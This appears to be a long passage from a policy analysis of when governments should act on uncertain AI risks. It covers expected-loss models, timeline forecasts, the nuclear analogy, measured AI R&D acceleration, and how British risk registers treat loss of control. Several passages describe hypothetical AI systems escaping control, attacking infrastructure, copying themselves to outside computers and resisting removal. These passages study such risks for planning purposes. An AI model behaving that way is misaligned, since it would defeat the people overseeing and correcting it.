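The claim is harder to test when the irreversible event is a loss of control. AI pioneers warned in September 2026 that the "window for action may close" if AI systems begin improving themselves, as Olson (2026) reported for Axios. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes several deadlines that such warnings can confuse, including the date when a system with certain abilities exists; the "Point of No Return," after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome; and the date when AI systems are visibly in charge. The Point of No Return matters most for deciding when to act, but it could pass unnoticed.

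Remedies can be hard to reverse too, which is a reason for caution about them. Governments rarely close a new agency or give up a surveillance power, and a rival will remember an arms buildup even after it stops. When both the danger and the remedy are hard to reverse, the fact that the danger is irreversible doesn't settle whether to hurry.

A middle course is to pay for the ability to act later. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action," which recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. The spending would include safety research, tools for verifying possible international agreements, and "break-glass plans" for crises. If preparation costs 1 and prevents the same damage, D has to exceed only 9 at p = 0.1, instead of 90. In practice, preparation prevents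 less damage than full action would, and some options conflict. For example, a government that builds the capacity to win a race may find it harder to persuade its rival to accept a pause.

### Short forecasts

On November 19, 2026, Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), which said that superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year" and described a possible runaway loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Many Defense One readers work in or around the American military. A forecast this short raises p because it implies a greater chance that the danger arrives during the year of waiting.

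The AI Futures Project had published its new forecast nine days earlier. Lifland and colleagues thought an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight* reported that an earlier panel of experts had been much more doubtful, giving a scenario of rapid progress a 23 percent chance.

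The two groups were forecasting different milestones, but their figures show how much the case for acting at once depends on the estimate used for p. If p were 0.23, D would have to exceed about 33 to justify acting at once. If p were 0.35, D would have to exceed only about 19, and if p were 0.65, only about 5.

Each of these figures is the chance that AI will have an ability, not that it will cause harm, so none of them is p. Suppose someone accepts the 35 to 65 percent and thinks that such an AI would have a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe before people could respond. Then p is between 0.035 and 0.065, and D has to exceed 276 at the lower value or 144 at the higher one. A catastrophe could easily be that large. But many experts disagree about how likely the ability is to lead to harm, and a headline about arrival dates leaves that out.

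Forecasts also change a great deal. The *AI 2027* team had named 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous coding, but Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* later reported that the team had pushed its dates back. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates forward again, moving Kokotajlo's central estimate for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, the group learned that AI was already speeding up progress at one company, by a factor it estimated at 1.7. Even its most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4 percent chance.

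A policy that followed each revised forecast would swing between complacency and emergency. Mowshowitz, who thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, sensibly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

He also writes that he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it in 2027. This is a problem for the model, which assumed that spending 10 would prevent all the damage. If the measure prevents only half, the required D at p = 0.1 doubles from 90 to 180. Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon can therefore make a government more anxious without making any available measure better value for money.

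### What nobody can rule out

Some arguments for urgency don't depend on a forecast. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, RAND researchers Chorev and Predd accept that nobody can know AI's exact trajectory. They recall that the attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's plans. They argue that policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events but had not planned for the most difficult consequences. They want leaders to prepare for AI events that could come this decade, whether or not those leaders expect rapid progress.

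The title overstates the argument. A government that literally assumed the worst would set p at 1, and any damage would then justify paying the 10 at once. Chorev and Predd instead ask for "humility and caution" in judging rival strategies, and for practical steps that reduce risks and improve American competitiveness. Their argument supports cheap preparation, which even a fairly low p can justify.

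Their historical examples are also selective. All three are surprises that happened, so preparing for them looks wise in hindsight. A fair test would also include dangers that governments prepared for at great expense but that never came.

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that not knowing when advanced AI will arrive is no reason to think it is far away. As support, it notes that over two years, forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their estimate for the first "truly general AI" from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033. This is a good answer to anyone who finds the uncertainty reassuring, but it doesn't show that advanced AI is close, since an unknown date could be late or early.

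The bare possibility of a catastrophe gives a government no reason to choose a pause over a crash program, because either might lead to disaster. A pause might let a reckless rival build superintelligence first, and a crash program might cause the loss of control it was supposed to prevent. The government needs some evidence that one of these is more likely than the other. If it considers only one danger, and that danger is large enough, "nobody can rule it out" appears to justify almost anything. At p = one in a million, D has to exceed about ten million, and someone who believes that human extinction would be worse than that will always act.

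### The atomic bomb as a precedent

Comparisons with the atomic bomb combine several of these arguments. The bomb killed on an enormous scale, two superpowers raced to stockpile it, and it went from a discovery in physics to a weapon within seven years. A listener who accepts the comparison is likely to raise their estimates of both p and D.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several cover the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible in theory but not whether anyone could build one. The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the danger early and tried to persuade colleagues to keep their results secret. According to Hatz, one study found that he had limited or ambiguous success.

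The page that compares AI forecasts also uses the example of Szilard, who could foresee nuclear chain reactions but could not predict when the bomb would be built. His example shows that a warning can be correct without a date, but it is less helpful for deciding which undated warnings are correct. Szilard could describe the physical process that would release the energy, whereas there is no agreed mechanism for loss of control over AI.

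The nuclear analogy has well-known weaknesses. AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies develop much of it, and it is harder to detect than a stock of uranium. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is not a particular weapon. But she thinks critics overlook that the comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies would not carry over, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

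If a crisis makes ambitious proposals respectable only briefly, reformers have a reason to hurry even when the danger itself is years away, though the crisis can make bad proposals respectable too. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose 2021 study Hatz reviews, found that between 1944 and 1951 serious people considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive, including handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The United States presented one version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, where it failed amid Cold War suspicion.

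Nuclear history also gives reason to be wary of races. American leaders began the Manhattan Project largely because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany never came close. Their decision may still have been reasonable given what they knew, since even a modest chance of a Nazi bomb was intolerable. But the project continued after Germany surrendered and the threat that had justified it was gone. Secrecy also failed to preserve the American lead for long. Ord (2022), another of the works Hatz reviews, concludes from Soviet spying that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and little time would remain. This is a reason to start safety research early rather than to build faster.

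### Stories about AI and measurements of it

Some scholars think these arguments help to create the danger they describe. According to *AI in War and by the Military*, University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race between the United States and China to build AGI is largely a Western one. Chinese public statements emphasize economic modernization and, in formal texts, rules to prevent an arms race in military AI. He fears that the Western story could become self-fulfilling by serving as an excuse to cut corners on safety and by speeding up military adoption, as later parts of the debate over weapons show.

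The act-or-wait model shows how that could happen. Suppose the damage D is 60 and American officials put the chance of a decisive Chinese breakthrough at 0.1. They should wait, because D would have to exceed 90 to justify acting. A persuasive story about a race then raises their estimate to 0.2. This lowers the threshold to 40, so they launch a crash program. China sees the program and starts its own. A year later the chance really is 0.5, and the officials conclude that they were right to hurry.

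Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is limited because public statements are a poor guide to secret programs. A government that was racing might still talk about economic growth. But those who assert that China is racing also need evidence, and American statements about Chinese intentions are not enough. The literature review reasonably treats China's actual strategy as a question for research.

*Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays on AI and war, argues more broadly that stories about unstoppable progress make military AI appear inevitable and leave less room for democratic debate. In one essay, Marijn Hoijtink examines armed forces that treat war as a laboratory for new technology. She argues that failures do little to reduce their enthusiasm for experiments, because they can count each one as a lesson and look forward to the next trial. If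 she is right, such an organization would learn very little from the year of waiting in the model, since a bad result would never lower its estimate of what the technology can do.

*Disruptive Technologies for Security and Defence* treats a claim of "disruption" as a performative act, meaning that it can help bring about the future it describes. One of its examples is the European Defence Fund, which reserves 4 to 8 percent of its €8 billion budget for 2021 to 2027 (€320 million to €640 million) for disruptive technologies and similar work. This gives applicants a good reason to call their products disruptive. But the example doesn't show that the word caused the spending, because European governments may have wanted the technology anyway and chosen a fashionable word for it.

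A story can serve somebody's interests, as all these critics argue, and still be true. AI progress has been fast by measures that don't depend on stories. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

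*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling of overall AI progress may require a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so AI may have to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms also takes computers for experiments as well as researchers' work, so her simple model squares that figure, which gives a speedup in researchers' work of roughly four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. If the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

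Measured acceleration of this kind can justify haste. It raises p with an observation instead of a story. It also makes a year's delay matter more, because a government that waits a year would now miss about as much progress as two years brought at the old rate. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* argues on similar grounds that heads of government urgently need to prepare. It notes that AI systems went from completing 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision to 26 percent in five months. Richard Danzig, a former U.S. Navy secretary, relies even less on forecasts and argues for acting on what AI can already do.

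The measurement has weaknesses that policymakers should know about. When METR included models from all developers, the rate was only 1.4 times the earlier one, according to Bot Mutiny. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Some of these caveats did not reach the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with the doubling, while METR's estimate covered well-specified tasks and ranged from 1.3 to 3 times.

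Even at the lower figure, progress was faster than before, enough to make old timetables for regulation doubtful. But faster progress doesn't determine which policy a government should adopt. It led the AI Futures Project to call for a pause, and someone who believed in a decisive first strike could use it to call for a crash program.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect the American government's most sensitive networks, urged the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency cited recent discoveries by AI companies that threatened existing encryption, according to Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Eight technology companies,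 including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call, according to Kelley's *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

Yet the NSA, which was telling people to hurry, also joined the American cybersecurity agency and the White House's cyber office in a separate statement denying that recent AI advances posed an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes the phrase, and AiSeek's Japanese-language summary (2026) names the agencies involved.

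The reassurance is narrow if read literally. A threat that is not "immediate and widespread" may be distant, or it may be immediate for only a few systems. The NSA's advice also went first to the operators of national security systems, who have more valuable secrets and more capable enemies than most of the public.

The more important reason for urgency is that attackers can steal an encrypted message now and read it later. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. Suppose a network carries messages that must stay secret for ten years, and an enemy will be able to break its encryption in twelve. Any message sent more than two years from now will still be sensitive when the enemy can read it, so the operators have to replace the encryption within two years. If that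 takes four years, they are already too late to protect messages sent in the third and fourth.

DiMolfetta also reports the agency's warning that some hardware bought today may be impossible to secure later. Each such purchase makes delay more harmful, even if no attacker appears in the meantime. A deadline for new equipment was also near. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, wrote that one set of federal requirements would take effect on January 1.

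These deadlines change the calculation, because the government had already decided to replace the old codes. AiSeek reports that the existing timetable, which phases out older systems by 2030, stayed in place. The government would therefore have to pay the 10 whether or not the AI discoveries proved dangerous, and waiting could save only the extra cost of hurrying. If hurrying adds 1 to the bill, acting now costs 11 and waiting costs 10 + pD. At p = 0.1, acting now is better once D exceeds 10, instead of 90.

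Rushing could still do harm if operators adopted a new code that later proved weak. Kelley notes that Anthropic had separately published four papers on lattice problems, the mathematics behind some post-quantum codes. Those papers are a reason not to depend on any single replacement, although they did not show that the codes were weak, and AiSeek reports that the new method was much slower than existing ones at realistic key sizes. Otto reports that the episode had made agility, the ability to swap one code for another, the real measure of readiness. A network with that ability can correct a hasty choice, which removes much of the harm that acting quickly could do.

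The public could not check how serious the discoveries were, because the NSA did not disclose exactly what had prompted its call. The best evidence for METR's report was also secret, but the NSA's advice depended much less on the hidden evidence. Enemies were already storing messages, the replacement codes existed, and the government had committed to paying for them, so even a small chance of a serious weakness justified hurrying.

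## How governments score near and distant risks

The NSA could justify hurrying partly because the government had already agreed to pay for new encryption. For most dangers, governments must still decide how to divide money and staff, so they need a way to compare a flood with a cyber-attack or an escaped AI system. Britain has a formal procedure for this and publishes much of it. Officials write a scenario for each risk, then score its likelihood and the harm it would do. The procedure works well for dangers with long records, such as floods, but is much harder to apply to loss of control over AI.

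### How a risk enters the British assessment

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the British government's classified list of the most serious risks to the country. The National Risk Register is its public version. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published internal guidance on how officials decide what belongs in the NSRA. This guidance comes from an older edition, so some thresholds may have changed.

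To be included in the assessment, a scenario must be a civil emergency in law or otherwise pose a serious threat to national security, and do enough harm to challenge central government. It should also represent a whole type of event, to avoid near-duplicates. Finally, it must have a credible possibility of happening within two years, which generally means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. (The guidance elsewhere converts this to 0.00001 percent, but the correct figure is 0.001 percent.) For an attack, officials can instead rely on credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability and that the country is vulnerable.

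A department that wants to add a risk writes a case for it and cites original sources. A cross-government steering group then asks whether the scenario has consequences that no existing risk has, and whether it is much more likely than existing risks with similar consequences. Scenarios that fail go onto a list of "risks under review." Reasons for exclusion include low likelihood, close resemblance to a more likely risk, and too little evidence for an assessment.

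Loss of control could fail on the last of these grounds. It could also fail because its effects resemble those of other risks. A hospital without electricity needs generators whether a storm or an AI system cut the power. British planners prepare for consequences that many risks share. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) explains that nobody can predict perfectly how risks will unfold, so the government maintains stockpiles and response teams for any emergency.

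This is a good reason to leave out an AI scenario if its consequences are the usual ones. But a plan for restoring power normally assumes that the cause of the outage has ended, and an AI system that kept attacking during repairs would break that assumption. It might also cause many failures at once, but the NSRA scored only single events under the older guidance. The 2026 register partly addresses this by including eight "linked scenarios" alongside 87 standalone risks.

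The register can include risks that have no precedent. It lists a nuclear miscalculation between countries other than Britain and its allies, although no such nuclear exchange has occurred, and "disease X," a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. Officials can reason about these events from existing nuclear arsenals and past pandemics, while for loss of control of AI they have laboratory tests and arguments.

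### Worst cases, likelihood and impact

Each risk in the NSRA has a lead department that writes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of the event after discounting highly unlikely variations. This keeps officials from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The river flooding scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In the disease X scenario, up to half the population falls ill.

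The choice of scenario can mislead planners. Before Covid-19, the UK's worst-case pandemic scenario was an illness like influenza. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials have since widened their approach to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. Panels of outside experts, each with an independent chair, also review departments' work.

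Officials would disagree about the worst case for loss of control of AI before anyone had estimated a probability. An official who finds human extinction plausible would include it. A skeptic would discount it as highly unlikely and might instead describe an AI agent that disables a bank's payments for a week. Both would be following the instructions, but their scenarios would get very different impact scores.

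The table shows the likelihood scale and two of the impact measures from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025). Likelihood is the chance that the worst case happens at least once during the assessment period, which is two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism, and five years for accidents and natural hazards. Impact covers harm in seven areas: human welfare, behavior, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations.

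| Score | Chance within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials then plot each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact. Disease X scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Under the older guidance, the most serious risks on the grid probably need their own plans, while generic plans may be enough for the rest.

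The scales are crude at the extremes. A disaster that killed 2,000 people would score 5, and so would human extinction. This hardly matters to emergency planners, because both would overwhelm ordinary services. But a minister deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know that extinction is millions of times worse, which the grid doesn't show.

The lowest likelihoods are similarly hard to score. For malicious risks, officials estimate likelihood with a "yardstick" that intelligence analysts use to match words to percentages. Its lowest step, "remote chance," covers 0 to 5 percent, but the register divides that range among three scores. Calling an attack a remote chance therefore doesn't determine whether it should score 1, 2 or 3.

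A highly uncertain risk can still appear on the grid. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes confidence ratings based on the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind each score. Lines extending from a risk's position on the grid show the uncertainty. For a loss-of-control scenario, these lines might cover most of the grid, which would make the score a poor guide to spending but would show readers how little anyone knows about the risk.

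### The July 2026 register

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on July 14, 2026. It added seven risks, according to Defence Online (2026). They include cyber-attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems; interference in democracy; and a "digital resilience failure" like the worldwide computer outage of July 2024. The accompanying guide also mentions accidental disruption of data infrastructure, major disruption of the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network. That makes eight, so the government may have counted two related entries as one. It also removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies, because Britain now depends less on Russian gas.

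Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the three new cyber-attacks each have a 5 to 25 percent likelihood and a moderate impact, which means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. The digital failure's likelihood ranges from 1 percent to more than 25 percent, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. The government published this very uncertain score for a risk that had a recent example.

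None of these additions involves an AI system escaping control. In the guide, AI amplifies existing risks such as cyber-attacks by making them faster and easier for less skilled people to carry out. According to the guide, the government does not publish some highly sensitive risks, so the classified assessment could contain unpublished AI scenarios.

### Acute and chronic risks

The British government separates *acute risks* from *chronic risks*. Acute risks, such as terrorist attacks, are discrete events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks, such as climate change, are continuous challenges that wear down the economy, security or way of life over years. The 2026 guide lists "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as chronic.

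The NSRA once covered both kinds. Under the older guidance, departments were to describe the worst case for a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a set period. This is awkward for a problem such as organized crime, which has no clear beginning or end. Chronic risks last appeared in the full public register in 2020, and officials left them out of the 2022 NSRA. Reviews of the pandemic had meanwhile called for methods that handled chronic risks and cascading effects better. The Emergency Planning College's *UK Resilience Lessons Digest* (2023) drew together 52 recommendations from four such reviews and found this to be the second most common theme.

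The UK government published the replacement, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025. It names 26 risks in seven themes but publishes assessments of 25, because officials were still reviewing the risk from end-to-end encryption. Officials gathered evidence on each risk, held workshops about possible futures, and mapped how the risks could affect one another, but the analysis does not score risks for likelihood and impact.

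The entry on AI focuses on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. It covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, child sexual abuse material, job losses and the concentration of power in large technology companies. It also warns that AI could help people design biological weapons and that an AI arms race could make international agreement harder. It says progress may outpace safety measures but does not mention loss of control.

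"Chronic" is a reasonable label for most of these harms. Job losses and disinformation build up over years, and emergency responders can do little about either. The label also fits the passive form of loss of control, in which people gradually stop supervising AI systems. It fits the active form badly, because an AI system escaping and shutting down a power grid would be a discrete event requiring an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. In its 2025 register, the government acknowledged that AI has implications for both categories.

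### What each placement triggers

In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition of the register would include loss of control. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament, gives the reply of Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister. Jarvis did not answer yes or no, but said that the existing register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept its own AI risk register, which did include loss-of-control scenarios.

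These placements have different consequences. If a risk is in the NSRA, a lead department must ensure that response and recovery plans exist. The public register lists the capabilities needed, and local groups of emergency services and councils use it in their planning. The government also holds exercises. In Operation ALBISTON SHADOW in 2027, ministers and hundreds of officials will rehearse their response to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking.

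The government responds to chronic risks mainly by changing policy, such as by funding research or training. The 2026 guide adds one link to emergency planning. Whenever officials update the NSRA, the owners of acute risks have to show how chronic risks such as AI make their risks worse. This should lead the owner of a cyber-attack scenario to consider faster, AI-assisted hackers. Nobody has to consider an AI system acting on its own unless that would worsen a scenario already on the list.

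The consequences of an entry in DSIT's register are less clear. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) records an answer about the national risks the department is responsible for. Officials report these risks to a leadership team chaired by the department's most senior civil servant, and an audit committee scrutinizes them. The answer did not mention the AI risk register, so it is unclear whether an entry there requires anyone to write an emergency plan.

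Another question in February 2026 was about how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. In his March 5 reply, which also appears on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan described research by the AI Security Institute and the Alignment Project, which will distribute up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow human goals. This research might prevent a loss of control, but he named no one who would take charge if it happened.

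There is somewhat more coordination than Narayan described. The House of Lords Library reports that since autumn 2023 DSIT has had a Central AI Risk Function, which works with the Institute to reduce AI risks, including loss of control. The government also commissioned a July 2025 report from RAND on preparing for a loss-of-control incident. RAND recommended a shared definition with criteria for detection, plans in AI companies for escalating an alarm, and measures to contain a system quickly. The government had commissioned this advice on a sudden AI emergency, an acute risk, while its public documents described AI as a chronic one.

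### Expected loss

Governments can also compare risks by expected loss, as an insurer does. Suppose a cyber-attack has a 20 percent chance of happening each year and would cost £2 billion. Its expected loss is £0.4 billion a year. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost £5 trillion, more than Britain produces in a year. Its expected loss is higher than the cyber-attack's if its yearly chance exceeds

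£0.4 billion / £5,000 billion = 0.00008

or 0.008 percent, which is 1 in 12,500.

No method can measure an annual chance as small as 0.008 percent for an event that has never happened. It would take about 37,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the chance was no higher. AI systems would also have to stay the same throughout, but they change within months.

An analyst could try to estimate the chance by asking how likely it is that someone builds a dangerous system, that it tries to escape, that it succeeds, and that it then does £5 trillion of damage. If the highest reasonable estimate for each step is three times the lowest, the highest overall estimate is 81 times the lowest. The yearly chance might then lie anywhere between 0.001 and 0.081 percent, and the expected loss between £50 million and about £4 billion, so the analyst would not know whether the catastrophe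 ranked above or below the cyber-attack.

The British grid hides this problem. The cyber-attack has a 36 percent chance of happening at least once in two years, so it scores 5 for likelihood, and its cost scores 4 for impact. The catastrophe scores 5 for impact, and it scores 1 for likelihood over five years as long as its yearly chance stays below about 0.04 percent. Just under that limit, its expected loss is about £2 billion a year, five times that of the cyber-attack. At a tenth of that chance, its expected loss is half the cyber-attack's, yet it stays in the same square of the grid.

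The catastrophe matches the cyber-attack at a probability of 0.008 percent a year, eight times the old threshold of 0.001 percent for entering the NSRA. A catastrophe important enough to compete with the attack would therefore be likely enough to enter. But officials want evidence that the probability meets the threshold, and estimates as loose as the analyst's can hardly provide it.

As in the act-or-wait model, someone can rank a very unlikely disaster first by assuming it would do enough damage, so the calculation should not set a budget by itself. But leaving the catastrophe out because its probability is unknown amounts to treating that probability as zero, which is also an unsupported estimate. The calculation is more useful for finding how likely someone must think the catastrophe is to justify ranking it first.

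### Harm averted per pound

Governments should compare how much harm each pound spent on a risk would avert, because even a large risk may be a poor place to spend money if there is no good way to reduce it.

Suppose a department has £100 million to spend this year. Better cyber defenses would cut the yearly chance of the attack from 20 to 15 percent, averting an expected loss of £100 million, or £1 for each pound spent. Research on AI control would cut the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth. If that chance is 0.008 percent, the research would avert an expected loss of £40 million, or 40 pence for each pound spent. The two risks have equal expected losses, but the department should spend the money on cyber defenses.

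If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.02 percent, the two programs do equally well. At 0.1 percent, the research averts £5 in losses for each pound spent and is clearly better. But if it cuts that chance by only a hundredth, it averts just 50 pence. The ranking depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how well the research works, and nobody knows either figure. Someone convinced that AI is extremely dangerous could still reasonably oppose a research program they expect to fail.

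The uncertainty matters less for a cheap program. If the catastrophe has a 0.008 percent chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss is £400 million. The Alignment Project's £27 million would pay for itself if it cut that chance by about 7 percent for a single year. Officials could argue about whether it will, but they could find it a reasonable bet without settling the probability of catastrophe.

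### How the assessment period can remove a risk

Suppose experts agree that AI systems cannot cause the £5 trillion catastrophe in the next five years, but that the chance will be 1 percent a year after that. An assessment that looks five years ahead would leave the risk out, because its probability over that period is zero. An assessment that looks ten years ahead would give it a probability of nearly 5 percent and an expected loss of about £245 billion, compared with £4 billion for the cyber-attack over the same ten years.

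Waiting until the risk is five years away is safe only if five years is long enough to prepare. That may be enough time to stockpile generators, but it may not be enough to solve a scientific problem or negotiate an international treaty.

British governments have repeatedly changed how far ahead they assess national risks. The UK government's *Fact Sheet 2* describes an early National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) that covered the next 20 years. The 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* covered five years. By September 2019, according to StreetGuide's *Emergencies* (2019), the NSRA covered only two. The Cabinet Office later extended the period to five years for accidents and natural hazards, because it could assess them with confidence over a longer time. It kept two years for malicious risks, which can change faster. In the United States, the Annual Threat Assessment concentrates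 on the coming year.

Short assessment periods suit emergency planners, who have to decide now what to buy and whom to train, and a 20-year forecast of terrorist tactics would be mostly guesswork. But the rule favors risks that officials can forecast with confidence, which aren't necessarily the most important ones. The Chronic Risks Analysis is meant to fill this gap by looking further ahead. However, its public entry on AI leaves out loss of control, so neither document gives the public an assessment of that risk.

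The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the US Department of Homeland Security to assess catastrophic risks over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of each threat's likelihood and consequences where credible ones were feasible. The resulting report, RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), covers AI, asteroids, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Scientists can use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often large asteroids strike, but they have no comparable record for AI.

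Over a 30-year period, the catastrophe in the example would have about a 22 percent chance of happening, which would score 4 on the British scale. With an impact of 5, it would be in the same square as disease X. But every other risk would also look more likely. A pandemic with a 5 to 25 percent chance over five years has roughly a 26 to 82 percent chance over 30, which would put it in the top band. The government would have to redraw its bands, and a local flood team could not use the new scores to decide what to prepare for next winter. A separate long-range assessment is therefore more practical than extending the register's own period.

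### Planning with scenarios

When planners cannot estimate probabilities, they can describe several possible futures and ask which policies would work in each. *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's report on a review of the NSRA's method, recommends building scenarios to "actively explore uncertainty."

The Chronic Risks Analysis describes an exercise for organizations in which a group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short stories about how they might combine. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware while a shortage of skilled staff leaves many companies unprotected. The group follows the consequences from one to 20 years ahead. It then decides what to change now and what to adapt, exploit, keep or close down.

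The guidance tells participants not to limit themselves to what seems likely, but it also warns against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives" and suggests asking about the upside of a bad future. This is sensible advice for a company planning its workforce, though it could steer a group away from the most extreme AI scenarios, much as a reasonable worst case leaves out the least likely versions of an event.

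In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030:

- In "Unpredictable Advanced AI," highly capable open-source models surprise the world, and a few fast-moving people use them for both good and harm.
- In "AI Disrupts the Workforce," narrower systems automate many jobs and provoke a public backlash.
- In "AI 'Wild West'," many groups run moderately capable systems, and criminals have plenty of tools.
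- In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge," a system becomes so capable that nobody can test it for every use.
- In "AI Disappoints," progress is slow.

A government could use these scenarios to test a proposal to require developers to submit their models for inspection before release. Inspection would be useful in the first and fourth scenarios, although it might miss some dangers in the fourth. It would be less useful in the third, where some of the many developers would ignore the rule. It would not save jobs in the second, and it would probably add costs for little benefit in the fifth. A retraining program would be most useful in the second. Unlike a single score, this exercise shows which assumptions each policy depends on.

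Governments cannot use scenarios alone to decide how much to spend. Counting the futures in which a policy works treats them all as equally likely, which they are not. The "AI Disappoints" scenario, for example, was much less plausible after the acceleration METR measured in 2026 than it had been in 2023. Planners choosing between a retraining program and model inspections still have to judge which future is more likely, even if they never assign probabilities.

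A Canadian workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Ontario, applied scenario planning to AI. The discussion in such an exercise can be more valuable than the finished scenarios. Participants who put the chance of a rogue AI at 1 percent and those who put it at 30 percent can still agree on whom to call if one appears. They can also discover that nobody has the authority to disconnect a data center, which a government can fix without settling the probability.

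An April 2026 review of AGI forecasting ties security policy to demonstrated capabilities, so officials don't have to choose between forecasts that change every few months. For instance, the British government could decide in advance to move loss of control from DSIT's register to the NSRA once a model in a realistic test copies itself to outside computers and resists removal. This would also give an entry in DSIT's register a definite consequence.

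The weakness of such a rule is that a demonstration may come too late. Some tests are too dangerous to run realistically, and an AI system might first reveal an ability by using it. The threshold would therefore have to be set well below the ability officials fear, and the government would sometimes prepare for a danger that never arrived. In the act-or-wait model, this means spending a little on preparation early and delaying expensive measures until the evidence is stronger.

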